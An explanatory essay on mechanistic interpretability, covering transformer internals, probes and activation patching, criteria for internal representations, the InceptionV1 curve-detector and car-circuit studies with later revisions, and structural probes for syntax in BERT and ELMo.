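# Studying What Trained Neural Networks Represent: Probes, Circuits and the Case for an Empirical Science

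## What a trained network contains and how it can be examined

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. These networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and, in the form of large language models, write text. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples, so programmers don't choose the values themselves.

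Researchers can read every weight of a trained network. They can also run it on the same input as often as they like and get the same computation each time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But they have no account of the procedure the weights carry out, because nobody wrote one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms.

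One could write a whole language model as a single giant formula, but as Millière and Buckner note in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the formula would be useless for explaining why the model gave one answer and not another. They make the same complaint about the remark that a language model "just" multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. The remark is true, but it redescribes the model's behaviour without explaining what causes it.

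### How training sets the weights

Training a language model starts from random weights, which produce gibberish. The training program runs the network on a snippet of text and compares its prediction with the word that comes next. The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each item in a fixed vocabulary. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct item, so a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program then uses calculus to work out how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

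It repeats this trillions of times. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. Later stages of training use other measures of success but also work by adjusting weights.

The loss has no explicit term for grammar, geography or arithmetic. If a trained network has an internal state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that state probably developed because it helped to lower the loss, or because it accompanied something that did. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, vary with the input. Most research on learned representations studies these activations.

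### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the design with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a learned list of numbers and combines the list with information about the token's position. Each list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

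These lists then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feedforward network. Each of these parts computes something from the current list at a position and adds the result back to that list. The running total is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that carries the results of earlier layers to every later layer and does no processing itself.

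Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position in the text to another. They matter at the word "it", which could still refer to the chicken (if the sentence goes on "was too tired") or to the road ("was too wide"). From the residual stream at "it", a head computes a short list called a query. From each position up to and including "it", the head computes two more lists, a key and a value. It then scores each position *j* against the current position *i*:

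score(*i*, *j*) = (query *i* · key *j*) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and *d* is the length of the query. The softmax then turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1. Suppose the fractions are 0.5 for "chicken", 0.4 for "road" and 0.1 for everything else. The head adds up the values in those proportions, passes the total through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "it", which now contains information from both nouns. Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original design), each with its own weights, so different heads can pick out different relations between words.

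A transformer's neurons are in its feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, in the simplest version, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output then scales a fixed list of numbers, and the result is added to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, where one set of weights detects a pattern and another holds what to add when the pattern appears.

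After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at "it" into a score for every item in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A word like "was" should get a high score. Because everything in the stream was added to it, we can split the score for "was" into separate contributions from each head, each feedforward network and the original token, if we treat the model's final rescaling step as fixed. These contributions include only direct effects. An early head may contribute almost nothing to "was" directly and still be essential because of what later layers compute from its output.

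The individual numbers in the residual stream may not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate all the axes, adjust the matrices that connect to the stream, and get exactly the same behaviour. So researchers look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of activations treated as single axes. Take a state with only two numbers, (4, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading along that direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If readings were high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, the direction would be a candidate for how the network encodes grammatical number. Researchers can also intervene on the network by adding the direction to the state. Adding two units of it changes the state to (5.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 5.2.

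Researchers have more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because the cut-off at zero applies to each one separately, but they have to check whether this holds in practice.

### Benchmarks, probes and interventions

The most common way to study a network is to score its answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known solutions, without examining its internals. The score may be enough for choosing between two products, but it is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because very different procedures can earn the same score. Networks can memorise the labels of huge numbers of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn, so Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the first hypothesis to rule out. Testing the network on new questions helps rule out memorisation, but it doesn't reveal which of several possible methods the network used.

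Probing tests whether a property can be decoded from a network's activations. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb must agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". To find out whether a model's activations encode the subject's number, a researcher runs the model on thousands of labelled sentences and records the activations at a chosen point. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "singular" or "plural" from those activations, and tests it on sentences left out of the training. The simplest probe projects the activations onto a single direction and compares the result with a threshold.

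A good result has a precise meaning. The information that the activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows *h*. With as many plural subjects as singular ones, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds her test for information on this bound. It works in one direction only: if a probe fails, another kind of classifier might still succeed.

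But a probe may decode information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. Probes can also pick up accidental correlations, so researchers compare their results with results on control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

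To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. They alter an activation in the middle of a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and look at the output. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. More careful interventions edit a single property. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a language model from Google, to detect whether a word lies inside a relative clause. They then pushed the model's internal state across the probe's boundary, so that it encoded the wrong answer, and found that this shifted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The shift is evidence that the model uses information about relative clauses when choosing verbs, which a probe alone could not have shown.

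### Activation patching on a sum

Activation patching is the most common intervention in this research, and an arithmetic example shows how it works. Suppose a model correctly completes "2 × (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 × (2 + 1) =" with 9. A researcher suspects that some internal state *h*, at a particular layer and position, holds the bracketed sum. She runs the model on the second problem and saves *h*. Then she runs it on the first problem again, replaces *h* with the saved value, and runs the later layers as usual. If she is right, the model should now multiply 2 by 3 and answer 6, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

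The test is informative because rival guesses about *h* predict other numbers.

| What *h* holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The bracketed sum | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The number outside the bracket | 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 |
| The first number in the bracket | 2 × (2 + 5) = 14 |
| The second number in the bracket | 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 |
| The finished answer | 9 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 16 |

An answer of 6 is good evidence that *h* carries the sum in a form that later layers use, at least for this pair. But in the second problem 3 is both the bracketed sum and the number outside the bracket, so we can't be quite certain which 3 the swap carried over. Saving *h* from 4 × (1 + 6) = 28 instead would remove the doubt, since the sum hypothesis then predicts 14 and the others predict 32, 12, 18, 28 and 16. Testing more pairs strengthens the evidence, and researchers report the share of swaps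 in which the network's output matches the prediction. Even if every output matched, that would not show that *h* holds only the sum, or that the network handles longer expressions in the same way. Someone who tries thousands of candidate states should also expect a few to pass by chance.

Failure is harder to interpret. If the answer stays at 16, *h* may not hold the sum, or the network may keep a second copy elsewhere or spread the sum over several positions, of which *h* is only one. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found independent clusters of components that perform the same function, and "emergent self-repair", in which other components compensate for one that has been switched off. Either could hide a real effect. If the model instead answers 731, or produces no number at all, the swap has probably disturbed something besides the sum, and the result is weak evidence about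 the hypothesis.

Real language models seldom switch completely from one answer to another, so experimenters usually measure how much the probabilities change. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activation with its activation from "The capital of France is". The researcher records how much the probability of "Paris" rises, then repeats the test on other components to see which ones affect the answer.

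### When an internal state is a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Harding wants a stricter sense of the word that can be used to explain what a model gets right and wrong. She takes three conditions for representation in this sense from the philosophy of cognitive science.

The state must carry information about the property. This condition is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and such relations are common in the physical world, even where no system uses them.

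The network must also use that information for its task. Harding's test is to weaken the information about one property, leave the information about other properties unchanged, and check that performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the state encodes grammatical number, weakening that information should move both probabilities toward 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the state encodes number, because the model would still be getting number right.

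Finally, the state must be able to misrepresent. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information, which is always true as the paper uses the term. Harding gives the example of a BERT model, trained to judge grammar, that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that some state marks "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would push that state towards "noun", change as little else as possible, and see whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. If it does, the state misrepresented the word, and this explains the model's error.

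Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and treats the evidence for them as a matter of degree. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, instead proposes four jointly sufficient conditions: the state carries information, the system can exploit it, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The list has no separate condition for error. Yetman also objects to defining representation through success, since a person who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time but still has a map. That seems right, but the map in this example is correct and the person is misusing it. Harding's third condition concerns a state that is itself wrong but is used in the normal way, which is the case we need to explain a model's mistakes.

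These three conditions apply to every study in the following sections. Probing alone supplies evidence only for the first. A successful patch supports the second and partly supports the third. In the arithmetic example, *h* holds 3 while the bracket on the page adds up to 8, and the network bases its answer on *h*. A mistake the network makes without interference would be better evidence for the third condition, but it is harder to find.

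Engineers can improve a network without knowing what it has learned. They change the data or the design, train again and keep whatever scores higher on the benchmarks. Explaining what the network has learned is a separate aim, and a higher score does not show that anyone has achieved it. Some researchers have proposed pursuing this aim by treating the study of trained networks as a natural science.

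## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the proposal to study networks as natural objects

The best-known version of this proposal comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after much discussion with him, but warned that the result was his own interpretation. In Hubinger's account, Olah thought the field of machine learning rewarded the wrong things. Universities hired and promoted researchers for conference papers, which usually counted if they set a new benchmark record, or occasionally if they proved a theorem. Researchers therefore had little reason to find out why a technique worked, as long as it raised the score.

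Olah wanted the field to move to deliberate design, where researchers improve a network by first working out how it works. Many of them would catalogue the circuits that turn up in existing networks instead of building new models. He compared current practice to making a bridge by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges made that way may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

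He wanted this mainly for safety. With good enough tools, developers could check what a network had learned before releasing it, and start again if they found something dangerous. He was also unusually optimistic. He thought that people willing to inspect every neuron could translate a network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He had founded *Distill*, a journal that accepted explanations and interactive diagrams as research, to give such work somewhere to appear. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits in living things.

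### Three claims and three standards

The following year, the team set out its programme in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in *Distill*. *Zoom In* claimed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, which are often single neurons. It also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study both features and circuits rigorously. Its last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks with different tasks.

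"Zoom In" (2020) calls its three claims about neural networks speculative and compares them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support in 2020. The researchers had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically. If universality is false, researchers will have to catalogue the circuits of each network separately.

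Researchers also disagreed about how to judge such work. Olah and colleagues thought the field resembled what the historian Thomas Kuhn described as science without a paradigm, in which researchers disagree about what they are studying, how to study it and what counts as a result. People with a background in deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while people from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers treat the network as something like an organism and make falsifiable claims about it.

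Benchmarks and user studies evaluate a method, while the natural-science standard applies to a statement about a particular network, such as "this neuron detects curves". A true statement about a neuron may be of no use to anyone, and a method can help its users while giving them a false picture of the network. Statements about a whole network are hard to make precise, so Olah and colleagues proposed starting with small circuits, often of fewer than a dozen features. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Each statement about a circuit covers very little of the network. Olah and colleagues hoped that many such statements would eventually add up to an account of the network's behaviour, but they offered no example of this.

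### InceptionV1 and its curve family

Most of the evidence for the proposal came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers at Google published in 2014. It names what is in a photograph, choosing from categories that include about a hundred breeds of dog. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. The result is a map of where some pattern occurs. At position (*x*, *y*) the neuron's activation is

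*a*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*ₖ(*i*, *j*) × *a*ₖ(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*))

where *b* is a constant, *k* runs over the neurons in the layer below, and *i* and *j* run over the positions in the patch. If the patch is five positions wide and five high, 25 weights connect each pair of neurons. A positive weight means that activity at that position excites the later neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

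*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how the network progresses from raw pixels to detecting boundaries, simple shapes such as circles and spirals, eyes, and, crudely, very small heads. Ten neurons in the layer mixed3b seem to detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding to its own range of orientations. These neurons emerged even though the network was trained only to name objects.

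Curve detectors made a good test case. Most researchers accepted that networks learn to detect edges, but many doubted that any neuron really detects something like an ear or a face, and a curve is a modest step up from an edge. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020).

### Synthesised images, photographs and drawings

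A program can show what excites a neuron by building an image, changing its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, it produced a curve every time, even when the team rewarded it for making images that differed from one another. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire harder, so the curve must be a cause of the firing, whereas in a photograph it might only accompany the cause. But this method finds what excites a neuron most, so it could miss a second, weaker trigger.

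The team used photographs to study a single neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, but it was responding to the curves in them rather than to clocks as such. The team found this by multiplying each activation in the layer below by the weight that connects it to 3b:379, which gives the contribution of each part of the picture.

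Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them, into four groups: a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve more than 45 degrees off. The images that made the neuron fire strongly were nearly always in the first group. But the neuron very rarely fires strongly. It is usually silent or fires weakly, and it often fires weakly at images in which Cammarata saw no curve. Most of the images he would have counted as curves also seem to fall in this weak or silent range, because it contains so many more images. The team therefore declined to report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

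How much this matters depends on whether one counts firings equally or weights them by strength. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 in 10% of cases and at strength 500 in 0.2% of cases. The weak firings are fifty times as common, but both kinds contribute equally to the neuron's average output, since 10 × 0.10 and 500 × 0.002 both equal 1. By this second measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

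The remaining 45% is a lot for a neuron that is supposed to detect one thing. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attribute it to noisy images and labelling errors. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faintest curves were real. When the team visualized what had activated the neuron in the disputed images, many of the visualizations contained subtle curves. This gives some support to the labelling explanation, but the evidence isn't independent of the neuron. The visualizations are built from the features that feed 3b:379, mostly lines and smaller curves, so even an accidental activation might look like a faint curve.

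The next experiment is more convincing. The team gradually rotated photographs that strongly activated one curve detector. As the curve turned away from the detector's preferred orientation in either direction, the detector's activation fell and the next neuron in the family began to fire. A clock detector would presumably have kept firing, because the rotated photograph would still show a clock.

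The ten neurons cover the full circle unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors in the gaps, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These detectors were not apparent in any single neuron. Olah and colleagues had defined features as directions, so the discovery fits their first claim, but it also means that inspecting neurons one at a time can miss members of even the best-studied family.

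Photographs seldom contain clean curves, so the team also drew their own, systematically varying the radius and orientation. Some simple drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changes in colour or brightness made little difference. The team also tested angles to check whether the neurons would respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The neurons responded most to an angle when it was positioned to resemble their preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner.

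These drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The team concluded that the detectors are fragile and suspected that a deliberate search through all possible pixel changes would find worse cases.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

The tests so far examine only the neuron's inputs and outputs. The team could also look at how the network builds the neuron. The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. For an early and a late detector with the same orientation, the 25 connecting weights, viewed as an image, show a curve of positive weights surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

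An example with invented numbers shows why this detects curves. Suppose an image contains a curve in the right orientation, and the matching early detector fires at strength 4 at five positions along it. If the weights there are 3 and the constant *b* is −20, the late detector's activation is 5 × 4 × 3 − 20 = 40. If the curve is turned upside down, the early detector for the opposite orientation fires at those positions instead, with weights of −2. The total is then 5 × 4 × (−2) − 20 = −60, which the cut-off at zero turns into an activation of 0. In effect, the late detector responds to small pieces of curve that each run in the direction a large curve would take at that point.

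The same pattern of weights appears for every orientation, rotated to match. The detectors feed later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where one would expect a network to use curves. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many small weights, and although each is minor, nobody has shown that their combined effect is small.

The team found a larger circuit for dogs' heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. The team tested this account by removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. Olah and colleagues had this kind of test in mind when they said that claims about circuits are falsifiable.

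Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if they understood the algorithm behind the curve detectors, they should be able to write it themselves. *Curve Circuits* describes the artificial circuit they built, with weights set by hand rather than copied from InceptionV1. A short Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, which built up to curve detectors. When the team showed drawn curves to both versions, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

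The result shows that the team understood the weights well enough to build a working version by hand, and that the algorithm they describe is enough to produce most of the observed behaviour on simple drawings. The learned neurons do more than this, since they tolerate colours and textures, which the handmade version handled poorly. Some of the small weights that the team could not explain may account for the difference.

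These neurons meet Harding's three conditions for representation fairly well. They carry information about curves, and the weights show that later neurons take input from them as one would expect. There is less evidence that they can misrepresent. Errors probably occur, because a tiny change to a drawing can change the activation disproportionately, and noisy photographs may activate the neurons when no curve is present. To explain a mistake by the whole network, one would have to trace such an error through the later layers and find that the wrong label depended on it.

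### Striking patterns and summary numbers

Much of this evidence consists of pictures and people's judgements about them. By 2024 Olah had moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he and Jermyn defended this kind of evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. Their central idea is the "signal of structure": if an observation contains a pattern that nobody predicted and that is far too complex to be noise or an effect of the instrument, the pattern must come from the object under study, even if nobody can yet explain it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in the 1660s, needed no error bars. They would have shown something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things through his microscope and left them out. Olah and Jermyn consider the weights between curve detectors to be evidence of the same kind.

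They add the condition that one has to rule out every other source of the structure. Some methods for explaining image classifiers produce maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered. These maps can look well organised because they mostly reproduce the outlines of the original photograph, and they may reveal little about the network.

Olah and Jermyn are more suspicious of summary statistics than of pictures. Their standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They argue that interpretability researchers often invent a number to track some property and measure it carefully, but never establish that it does track the property. Their own team made a version of this mistake with sparse autoencoders, when a change to the training method looked promising on summary statistics until they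 inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

They argue that quantitative measurement works well in mature sciences because researchers there usually know which few hypotheses are plausible. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and measurements comparing the listed explanations would not have revealed the omission. Interpretability may be in a similar position. They also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. The signal of structure offers only partial protection, because a researcher can be certain that a pattern is real and still be wrong about what it means.

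In 2026, Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford University and began his career in pure linguistics, expressed some sympathy for this position but was wary of it. He had seen what can happen to a field that never settles its standards. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995, and linguists joke that after thirty years of intense study it is still only a program. Potts's main objection is that without benchmarks, the field follows fashion, and popular groups get attention whatever they do while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. If an outsider's odd idea does well on a benchmark, people will probably look at it.

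Potts agrees that benchmarks can keep researchers refining old ideas. He proposes building them cheaply and replacing them often. His group built AxBench, which compares methods for steering language models, in a few months with a very small budget. He thinks Anthropic could produce a new variant every week without noticing the cost.

Changing the benchmark every week would largely stop people from tuning their methods to one fixed test. It would also help with the problem of fashion, which Olah and Jermyn hardly address and which is awkward for them because they work at one of the most influential laboratories. But someone would still have to decide each week what the benchmark should measure, and a new metric can fail to track the property of interest just as an old one can. Benchmarks also rank methods, so they would rarely settle whether a particular claim about a particular neuron is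 true. That requires examining the network again, as researchers have since done with InceptionV1.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

*Zoom In* also described 4e:55, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and that became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to cats and cars separately rather than to some subtle property they share, because the synthesised images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They regarded such neurons as a major obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations that researchers cannot examine separately.

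A circuit elsewhere in the network seemed to explain how polysemantic neurons arise. In a layer called mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The team found no equally clean car detector in the next layer, where the car neuron's output seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because the network had separated cars from everything else before mixing them up again, the team concluded that the mixing served a purpose. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so a network could use the same neurons for both and leave other neurons free, as long as later layers could tell the two apart. The team called this superposition, and it became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons in language models as well.

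Cammarata, one of the circuit's two discoverers, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that he and Olah had thought the network was hiding the car in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the connections reflect ordinary generalisation. The circuit was the only one of its kind that they showed and the only one he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

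If he is right, the signal of structure worked as Olah and Jermyn describe, but the field still reached a wrong conclusion. The weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons were real. The mistake was to interpret them in a way that implied something downstream could recover the car, and *Zoom In* reported no test of that. A benchmark for interpretability methods would probably not have caught the error either, but it could have been caught by deriving a prediction and checking it, the standard Olah and colleagues had themselves proposed.

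Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, has also changed his mind about 4e:55. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, the sort of shared property that the 2020 essay had ruled out. Unlike the essay's account, this one predicts that a plain drawing of a V, with no fur or metal in it, should excite the neuron to some degree, much as plain drawn curves excited 3b:379.

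The team had found a similar case in 2020. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward curves that also responded at two other angles. The team learned from photographs that it was detecting the rims of cups and pans seen from the side and above. This explained all three responses, but the team had missed it while they thought of the neuron as a curve detector.

Cammarata argues more broadly that InceptionV1 was hard to interpret mostly because of its old design. When he and his colleagues first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. He has since retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and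 found them broadly interpretable throughout. In 2020 Olah challenged the field to fully understand one non-trivial network and named InceptionV1 as the obvious target. Cammarata describes the retrained network as the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

In 2019, as Hubinger recorded, Olah suspected that weaker networks are hard to interpret because they lack room for complete concepts and use confused ones instead. A shortage of neurons plays a similar role in superposition. In Cammarata's small networks, however, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons respond to specific cars. The lack of space made the concepts coarser but did not mix in unrelated ones.

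The figure of 99 to 100% calls for some caution because it depends on what a rater accepts as easy to interpret, and Olah and Jermyn advise people to distrust this kind of summary statistic. Cammarata has put the network online for anyone to browse, which is a better safeguard than a more precise percentage would be. The new network can't show what was happening in the messy original, but he has separate evidence on that. He retrained the original design, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find as they developed. They seemed to branch out into related material rather than collect unrelated things at random.

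His explanation is mostly about the later layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* concerns the early ones, where a sparse autoencoder split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. Those parts may also turn out to be related on closer study, but for now they are evidence against the view that InceptionV1's own neurons are always the right units.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its reception has been mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center put the share of the leading models' internals that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Neither criticism contradicts the findings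 about InceptionV1, and Hilton's concerns much larger networks. Later detailed work has also studied language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in these models can also be described concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total.

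## Probes for grammar and for truth in language models

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 started with a neuron and asked what it responds to. In much of the research on language models, researchers instead start with a property that already has a name, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, and train a probe to find it in the activations.

### Building a linear probe

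Take the earlier example of a probe for whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Each saved list of activations, *h*, gets a label *y*, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The probe has one weight for each entry of *h*, collected in a list *w*, and one extra number *b*, the bias. It computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so we can read *p* as the probe's probability that the subject is plural.

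If *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, then *w* · *h* + *b* = 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if the subject is plural, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if it is singular. The fitting program lowers the loss by adding a small multiple of (*y* − *p*) × *h* to *w* and the same multiple of (*y* − *p*) to *b*. For a singular subject, *w* moves in the direction −0.82 × (2, 1), so the probe will give a similar state a lower score next time. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

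The test on left-out sentences is more informative the more those sentences differ from the training sentences. If they follow the same template, the probe may score well by relying on a quirk of that template.

### Parse trees as distances

A probe of this kind produces one output per word or sentence, but grammar also relates words to each other. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", although the chef is the one who has run out. Linguists show these relations with a parse tree, which links words that belong together grammatically. "Chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four.

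Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees of this kind in BERT and in ELMo, an older model that reads a sentence word by word. They guessed that some part of the activation space might arrange words so that distances match the tree. Their probe is a matrix *B*, which converts each word's activations *h* into a new list of numbers. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* is then

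*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squares of the entries. If the converted difference between "chef" and "was" is (1, 0, 0, 0), the squared distance is 1, and if the difference between "store" and "was" is (1, 1, 1, 1), it is 4. In this invented case each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so the squared distance equals the number of links. Hewitt and Manning fitted *B* to make the squared distances as close as possible to the number of links for every pair of words in a large set of newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand.

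For new sentences, they computed all the distances and joined the words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted how many true links they had recovered.

| What the probe received | True links recovered | Rank correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| No activations: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
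| An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained network, which mixes information between words at random and has learned nothing about grammar from context. The probe still recovers almost 60% of the links from it, so training accounts for about 23 of BERT-large's 82.5 points. A second probe, which matched the length of each converted vector to the word's depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time in BERT-large and 64.4% in the untrained network. The tree also occupies few dimensions. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per word, but letting *B* keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

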